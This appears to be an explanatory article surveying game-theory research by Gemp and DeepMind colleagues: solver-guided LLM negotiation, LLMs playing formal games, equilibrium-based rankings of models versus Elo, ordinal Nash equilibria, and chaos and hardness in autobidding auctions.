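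Solving a new game for every conversation is slow, so the team also trained a small neural network to imitate the solver. The network received a numerical summary of the dialogue and predicted the solver's probabilities for each instruction. Gemp and colleagues tested it with another game, in which each player chose an LLM to negotiate for them. At the approximate equilibrium for fruit trading, players chose the LLM with the imitation network about 76% of the time and the unguided LLM otherwise. For scheduling, they chose the LLM with the network 44% of the time, so the network probably didn't help there. The researchers suspect that the summary captured the tone of a conversation but little about which day to propose.

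They acknowledge other limits, including how much computation the method needs. If two players write two messages each, with four tones to choose from and one sampled message per tone, the full tree needs 340 messages and 256 scored dialogues. Sampling two messages per tone raises this to 4,680 messages and 4,096 dialogues. The models also assume that players have the same payoffs and action spaces, and LLMs are not fully reliable as judges. Finally, the guidance enters only through the prompt, so the LLM doesn't learn to reason better.

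### More strategic, but better for whom?

In Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* (2024), Gemp said the project aimed to make language models "more strategic". One example was a researcher answering a harsh review of a paper. An LLM assigns probabilities to possible replies, so one can build a game tree like those for poker, compute Nash equilibria and rank the possible rebuttals. Athul Paul Jacob, then a doctoral student at MIT, contrasted this with his own "consensus game", in which two modes of one LLM earn points for agreeing on an answer. Jacob's group was using game theory to make models more accurate at general tasks, while Gemp's was recasting everyday situations as games. Gemp later gave a tutorial on evaluating AI agents at the 18th International Symposium on Algorithmic Game Theory, according to the University of Bath's *Tutorial Speaker* page.

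A more strategic model is not necessarily better for everyone. In the invented game, if a solver correctly finds the symmetric equilibrium and both players follow it, Ann and Ben earn 1.5 each on average, because a quarter of the time both are assertive and the talks fail. They would earn 2 each if both were submissive, but either could then gain 1 by becoming assertive. The game has two other equilibria, in which one player is always assertive and the other always submissive, and these reach the best possible total of 4 but split it 3 to 1.

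Gemp and colleagues warn of this problem in the steering paper's ethics statement. Strategic agents may be more rational, they write, but even well-intended behaviour can leave the group with a high price of anarchy (4/3 in the invented game). Strategic agents can also exploit others. They cite a 2023 experiment on driving coordination, in which people's norms of reciprocity could collapse when they left decisions to AI assistants. They call for agents that are rational and also produce high welfare, and suggest using simulations to learn how to constrain and regulate them. They also ask whether LLMs that are more assertive than people on average might make people more assertive too, and argue for forecasting such effects.

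The solvers in the tests did not optimize for this goal. CFR does not select for equilibria with a high total payoff. The reported results measure what players gain by switching strategies, so they don't show whether the two sides together ended up better off. The statement describes finding the best equilibrium for a group as an open area of research.

### Do LLMs still need an outside solver?

The 2024 tests used models that are now several generations old. Gemp's next paper with Bachrach and Lanctot, *Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), still supported the premise, though with an LLM from 2023. It tested Llama-2-70B by having it play small formal games directly. In the troop-allocation game Colonel Blotto, 12 of the 13 allocations the LLM favoured were easy to beat. Its two favourites left two battlefields empty, so they could draw at best. Asking the LLM to reason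 about its opponent first helped only a little.

The researchers then put the LLM in a loop. It proposes responses to a likely opponent, the program turns these into a new strategy, and the next round responds to that. They tried three versions, which differ in the opponent they assume:

- One assumes that the opponent plays the latest strategy. In Blotto it went round in a three-step cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and ended up fully exploitable, with a score of 1.
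- Another assumes an even mixture of all earlier strategies, and reduced exploitability in Blotto to 0.22.
- The third, based on PSRO, assumes a Nash equilibrium of the strategies found so far. It reached 0.27 in Blotto and did best in an auction where losers also pay their bids, with 0.06 against about 0.64 for the others.

All three beat the unaided LLM in most rounds of Blotto, but the PSRO version earned no more than the unaided LLM in the auction. Exploitability scores also need careful interpretation, because the unaided LLM sometimes scored fairly well just by choosing almost at random. Kempinski and colleagues hoped that developers could eventually train LLMs on data from such loops and then stop using the loops.

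A larger DeepMind team that included Gemp and Lanctot divided the work differently, with the LLM describing the game and a search algorithm choosing the moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026), an LLM receives a game's written rules and records of five games, then writes the game as a Python program. The system tests the program against the records, and the LLM fixes errors until every test passes or the budget runs out. The search algorithm then uses the program to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move. For games with hidden cards, the LLM also writes a function that estimates what the other players might hold.

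Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs, and the team compared the programs with search against the same model choosing moves directly. The programs matched or beat it in 9 of 10 games. The team had invented four of the 10 so that the LLM couldn't have seen them in training, and the one exception, Hand of War, was among these four. In gin rummy, the program reproduced fewer than 80% of unseen transitions correctly but still won, mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time.

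Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a program's accuracy on randomly played games doesn't show whether it is good enough to play with. Random players may rarely trigger a rule that matters a great deal in games between strong players.

Newer LLMs do much better without help. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new two-player betting games and ran a tournament of 12 models, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came seventh. They thank Gemp and Lanctot for discussions and feedback. The researchers could solve 27 of the games exactly, and in those they had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. OpenAI's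 GPT-6 Astra made decisions that were as good as any alternative against the equilibrium 99.1% of the time.

A player who breaks even against an equilibrium strategy can still be exploited. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, Ann's bias towards rock did her no harm while Ben randomised evenly, but he could have exploited it. The tournament models have a mild form of this weakness, since they rarely randomise as an equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always give the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the top models. Their calculation assumes that a model plays all its other moves at equilibrium, so the full figure could be higher. A solver could still help by supplying the right probabilities.

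So the 2024 premise no longer holds for the best models in small, purely competitive games. It is less clear whether it holds in negotiation or in large games, the hardest of which were too big to solve in GENSTRAT. Models' rankings in the betting games closely matched their rankings across six other games, including a market and a negotiation, but this shows only which models are better than others. The main results also come from single deals, in which players have little chance to learn about each other. Neither GENSTRAT nor Game of Thoughts repeats the 2024 test of solver guidance in free conversation.

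Cooperation is a different problem that better strategic reasoning may not solve. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six LLMs to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In one-shot games, the modern models almost always defected, with or without extended reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average was 0.07. An outside solver would not help, because it would also recommend defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

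Changing the rules helped. Repeated play with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, a mediator who could act for the players raised it to 0.70, and contracts that make players pay each other for particular actions raised it to 0.80. Showing the models a new partner's record was much less effective, at 0.32 or lower. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users moving to whichever models earned the most. Without any new rules, the average fell to 0.02, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it rose to at least 0.99.

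The invented game shows why a contract can work. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a player who is assertive towards a submissive partner must pay that partner 1.5. Against a submissive partner, being assertive then earns 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from joint submission. Against an assertive partner, being submissive earns 2.5, while being assertive earns nothing. Each player now does best by being submissive whatever the other does, so both earn 2. This comes close to the goal in the ethics statement, but it depends on someone enforcing the payment. The same problem arose for the Diplomacy agents when their contracts stopped being binding.

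## What is Gemp working on now?

The ranking of models from a tournament such as GENSTRAT depends on how the organisers combine the results. In 2025 and 2026, Gemp has worked on ways to combine such results, mostly with Marc Lanctot and other DeepMind colleagues. They have also studied equilibria in games without numerical payoffs, and advertising auctions in which software places the bids.

### How copies distort a ranking

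The Elo system, designed for chess, gives each player a rating θ and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((θ_j − θ_i)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, applied the same idea to language models. Users submit prompts, two models answer, and the better answer counts as a win.

Such a rating measures average performance, so it depends on which prompts people send. Suppose model A writes better code and model B writes better poems. With one prompt of each kind, each model wins once and their ratings are equal. If someone adds two near-copies of the coding prompt, A wins three times out of four and moves 191 points ahead, although neither model has changed.

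Copies of models also distort ratings. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have equal ratings. Adding a second copy of B gives A two wins and one loss, and C one win and two losses. Lanctot, Kate Larson and others described this weakness in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). They proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, then combining the rankings with a voting rule.

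In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when developers try to maximise Elo ratings. Each simulated model had a list of abilities, and each new model had to earn the highest rating so far. Over 32 trials, the models specialised in whichever skills the initial prompts over-represented. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build benchmarks, made the specialisation worse.

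### A game between prompts and models

Their alternative is a game with three players. One chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. A judge compares the answers and gives the king a score between −1 and 1. The rebel gets the opposite score, unless it chose the same model as the king, in which case it gets −1. The prompt player's score is the size of the gap between the answers, whichever model wins, so it favours prompts that separate the models.

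A model's rating is how much the king would gain by always choosing that model while the other players keep to their equilibrium strategies. No rating can be above zero, because no player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium. Adding ten copies of a prompt gives the prompt player no new options, so it doesn't have to change the result.

The game has many equilibria, however, and copies can affect which one an algorithm finds. A standard method starts with every player choosing evenly among their actions and gradually reduces the randomness. With one copy of prompt A and three of prompt B, an even start puts 75% of the probability on B. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a measure of randomness, "affinity entropy", that accounts for copies. With this measure, the method starts with half the probability on A and the other half divided among the copies of B.

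They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts from the arena-hard benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro initially ranked first, so they added up to 500 redundant prompts on which it did badly. With 250 added, its Elo ranking had already fallen sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though rankings changed gradually when the team added near-copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge and may have preferred its own answers, so Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking of models.

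*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025), which Gemp also co-wrote, avoids having to choose one equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, the looser kind that CFR approaches in games that are not zero-sum. The algorithm finds the pattern of joint play that makes the most tempting deviation as unattractive as possible. It fixes the ratings of the strategies that set this limit, then repeats for the rest. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Copying a strategy only repeats an existing constraint, so the ratings don't change.

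On Livebench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, Elo and simple averaging gave nearly identical ratings that separated the leading models, whereas deviation ratings tied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for first place. Each was particularly good at something different, such as Claude at generating code and Gemini at summarising.

The tie is reasonable if we don't know what a user needs. But repetition sometimes reflects what users need rather than a bias. If most users ask for code, a rating that gives coding more weight is useful to them, and a method that ignores copies discards that information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory, in which every voter is supposed to count.

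### How Elo does in practice

Elo looks better in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), a later study by Lanctot, Larson, Gemp and Michael Kaisers. The study compared methods by how quickly they find the right ranking when every test costs money. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking.

The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds in finding and ordering the top three of eight agents, where 0 is perfect. The artificial data had 50 tasks and a known true ranking. The Atari data came from 57 video games.

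| Method | Artificial tasks that mostly agree | Artificial tasks that differ more | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Elo was never the best but did fairly well everywhere. Averaging was excellent on the artificial data and failed on Atari, where scores from different games are hard to compare. Proportional representation, which concentrates on a small set of tasks chosen to represent the rest, did best when the artificial tasks differed more. Nash averaging, an older equilibrium method, did badly because it pits the agents against an opponent who picks the tasks on which they score worst. Those tasks can be unrepresentative. (Its Atari figure is for a version that learns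 round by round.)

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), by Gemp, Lanctot, Larson and others, had introduced the method that did best on Atari. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. The best solution to the method's objective always ranks such a candidate first, but Elo can fail to do so. The method's error on Atari was 42% lower than Elo's, but the test may have favoured it. Nobody knows the true Atari ranking, so the researchers measured error against the ranking that disagrees least with the individual games, and the method minimises a smoothed version of that disagreement.

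These results are consistent with the earlier criticism of Elo, because Lanctot and colleagues did not flood the data with copies or test deviation ratings or the three-player game. Elo seems a sensible default when the organiser controls the tasks, but it is riskier on a public leaderboard where anyone can submit the same prompt many times.

Gemp's tutorial at the algorithmic game theory symposium in Bath covered statistics, probabilistic choice models, game theory and social choice theory, and the advantages and drawbacks of each. The University of Bath says it was based on a tutorial of the same name at the 2025 AAMAS conference.

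### Equilibrium without numbers

Voting is also central to *Nash without Numbers*, which Gemp wrote with Lanctot, Larson and Crystal Qian and released in May 2026. Nash equilibrium normally requires a numerical payoff for every outcome. People often can't supply these numbers, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer.

Gemp and colleagues define a context-ordinal game, in which each player ranks their own actions separately for each combination of the other players' actions. In rock-paper-scissors, Ann might prefer paper to rock if Ben plays rock, and rock to paper if he plays scissors. She doesn't have to say whether beating rock is better than beating scissors.

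If Ben randomises, Ann needs a way to combine these rankings. The researchers treat each ranking as a ballot, weighted by the probability that Ben plays the corresponding action, and use a voting rule to pick the winners. A best response for Ann is any mixed strategy that uses only winning actions. If the rule returns probabilities instead, a best response is any mixture the rule allows. A context-ordinal Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone plays a best response in this sense.

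In the paper's example, Ben plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. The Borda rule gives an action 2 points for first place on a ballot, 1 for second and 0 for third.

| Ben plays | Weight | Ann's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | Paper, rock, scissors |
| Paper | 30% | Scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 45% | Rock, scissors, paper |

Rock scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.15. Scissors scores 1.05 and paper 0.80, so Ann's best response is rock. Ordinary payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss give the same answer, since each Borda score here is the average payoff plus 1.

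Another voting rule can give a different answer. In head-to-head votes on the same ballots, paper beats rock by 55% to 45%, rock beats scissors by 70% to 30%, and scissors beats paper by 75% to 25%. There is no Condorcet winner. A rule called maximal lotteries handles such cycles by choosing probabilities that no alternative beats on average. Under this rule, Ann would play rock 50% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 10%.

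### When these equilibria exist, and why they are hard to find

An equilibrium exists if each player's set of best responses is convex and has no sudden breaks as the other players change their strategies. For example, if action A is ahead and the ballots gradually shift until it ties with action B, every mixture of A and B, including pure A, must count as a best response at the tie. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition. For rules that don't, the researchers add a little random noise to the ballots, which smooths the best responses and guarantees an equilibrium of the smoothed game.

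Finding one can be hard even when two players have opposed interests. Efficient algorithms exist for ordinary zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But suppose one player picks an AI agent and the other picks a task to defeat it. If the first player switches to a better agent, their Borda score rises, but the second player's score may stay the same because that player ranks only tasks. The scores then don't cancel out, so the zero-sum algorithms don't apply. Not every such game is necessarily hard, but theorists know of no efficient algorithm for two-player games in general. With maximal lotteries, even if you know which actions have positive probability, you still have to solve a system of quadratic equations, which is NP-hard in general.

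The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer had conjectured that defining mixed equilibria from rankings "cannot be done without access to cardinal utilities", meaning numerical payoffs. He instead proposed an equilibrium that relies on a mediator. Gemp and colleagues' definition is a counterexample to his conjecture if we accept a voting rule as a reasonable way to choose a best response. If each ballot's scores are the player's actual payoffs, the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

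However, the answer depends on the voting rule, and Borda in effect assigns numbers of its own. Rankings also leave out how much an outcome matters. An action that is slightly better 60% of the time and disastrous otherwise would win a majority vote against a safe alternative. The researchers bound this loss for two players who repeatedly respond to each other's past play. When payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player's payoffs add up to 1 for every action by the other, players could still gain up to 3/4 by deviating, compared with a guaranteed limit of 1/2 with full payoffs.

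### Atari agents and elections among strangers

Gemp and colleagues first applied the theory to a game in which one player chooses an Atari-playing agent and the other chooses a video game. They graded each agent on each video game by the quartile of its score, so they never had to compare scores across video games. Their algorithm repeatedly responded to all the ballots from earlier rounds, adding less noise over time. They ran it with ten random seeds.

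The strongest agent was Rainbow, which uses deep reinforcement learning. Earlier work had ranked it first under nine voting rules when every video game counted equally. In the new analysis, it still ranks first when an opponent chooses the video games. This result depends on the grading scheme, because grading by quartile ignores differences within a grade.

The second experiment used data that Qian and others had collected from 115 online elections with 460 participants. Each group of four elected a leader, whose quiz score determined the group's pay. Participants rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the other three members. The two most willing entered a run-off, and the rankings of the other two members decided it. With 11 ratings and 6 rankings to choose from, each participant had 66 possible actions. Participants also reported whom they wanted to win.

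About 30% of the elections were in equilibrium under maximal lotteries. In the other 70%, at least one participant seemed able to get a better result by answering differently. In one of these elections, a participant called Koala gave a high willingness rating and won, despite ranking themselves third. Had Koala given a lower rating, the run-off would have been between their first and second choices.

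This is weak evidence that people vote badly. Participants could not see each other's choices, and the researchers told them in the instructions that honest rankings were in their interest. The 70% figure may also be a little too high, since the researchers found that their sampling method had wrongly flagged another participant in Koala's election.

Equilibrium play was not always better for the group. In another election, the participants' actual choices were in equilibrium and elected Rabbit, the Condorcet winner. When the researchers computed an equilibrium for the same election using Borda, Bear won more than 99% of the time.

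### Auctions in which software bids

Gemp's work on auctions also concerns which equilibrium a group reaches, and whether it reaches one. An autobidder is a program that bids for ad space on behalf of an advertiser, who sets a goal such as getting as much value as possible while receiving at least a dollar of value for every dollar spent. In the model Gemp and their coauthors study, an autobidder multiplies its value for each ad slot by the same number, called the multiplier, and bids the result. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The spending limit applies to the total across all slots, so an autobidder that gets one slot cheaply can overpay for another.

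A natural rule is to raise the multiplier while total value exceeds total payment, and lower it when payment exceeds value. But each change alters the prices that others pay, so they adjust their multipliers too. Georgios Piliouras, Kelly Spendlove and others showed in 2024 that multipliers may never settle, though they found the movement regular enough to predict fairly well.

In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show that it can be much less regular. They prove that autobidders whose multipliers change continuously can imitate a broad class of systems of differential equations as closely as desired. The class includes Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit famous for its chaotic behaviour.

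The main obstacle was that some variables in the circuit reinforce each other, whereas autobidders compete. A rise in one autobidder's multiplier m tends to hurt the others. The researchers added an extra autobidder whose multiplier stays close to 3 − m. When m rises, the extra autobidder's multiplier falls, which benefits one of its rivals.

Because closely imitating the equations doesn't guarantee chaos, the researchers simulated the auction and found that small differences grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every seven units of time. They also numerically checked the main geometric condition from an earlier computer-assisted proof of chaos in the circuit, but without that proof's rigorous error bounds. The imitation theorem is proved, but the evidence for chaos in the imitated circuit is strong but partly numerical.

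The results for bidding in separate rounds are fully proved and need only two autobidders and two items, but they require a large learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment. Suppose an autobidder's surplus is 2 − m, and after each round it multiplies m by e^(η(2 − m)), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, a multiplier of 1.5 moves to 1.93 and then to almost exactly 2, where it stays. With η = 2, it jumps to 4.08, then 0.06, then 3.07. This update rule is the Ricker model from population biology, one of the classic chaotic systems that the paper connects to autobidding. Smaller steps would not remove the source of instability in the continuous-time results, which don't depend on a learning rate.

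Unpredictable bidding isn't necessarily wasteful. Gaitonde and colleagues showed in 2023 that some closely related bidding rules deliver at least half of the best possible total value even if they never converge.

### Why good auction equilibria are hard to find

The total value at equilibrium is also at least half the maximum, since the price of anarchy is at most 2. For example, Ann values slot 1 at 100 and slot 2 at 1, while Ben values only slot 2, at 100. Ann gets slot 1 for free, so she can bid 150 for slot 2 and pay Ben's bid of 100, receiving 101 in value for 100 in payments. Ben can't outbid her without overspending. The total value is 101, but it would be 200 if Ben got slot 2. If a third bidder pushed the price of slot 1 up to 100, Ann would have no surplus left, and Ben would win slot 2.

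Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* to prove that finding a good equilibrium is NP-hard. They start from a known hard problem, assigning labels to satisfy as many constraints as possible. High and low multipliers stand for true and false. A satisfied constraint pushes up a price, as the third bidder does for Ann, and its part of the auction produces about 2 units of value. Otherwise, an autobidder wastes its surplus and that part produces about 1. It is NP-hard to tell whether all the constraints can be satisfied or only a small fraction can, so it is also hard to tell a total value near 2 per constraint from one near 1.

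Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an equilibrium within any constant factor below 2 of the best one. It is NP-hard even to decide whether some equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half of the best possible value. In the auctions used for the proof, finding an equilibrium is easy, and only finding a good one is hard. Approximating the seller's revenue is NP-hard, even within a certain factor that grows with the size of the auction. Later work on computing equilibria, including *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026), cites the result.

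If the auctioneer can estimate advertisers' values and use the estimates as minimum prices, the factor of 2 falls to 2/(1 + γ), where γ measures the estimates' accuracy from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.5 it is about 1.33. These are worst-case results, so they rule out an efficient method that works for every auction but leave open whether real advertising markets are easier.
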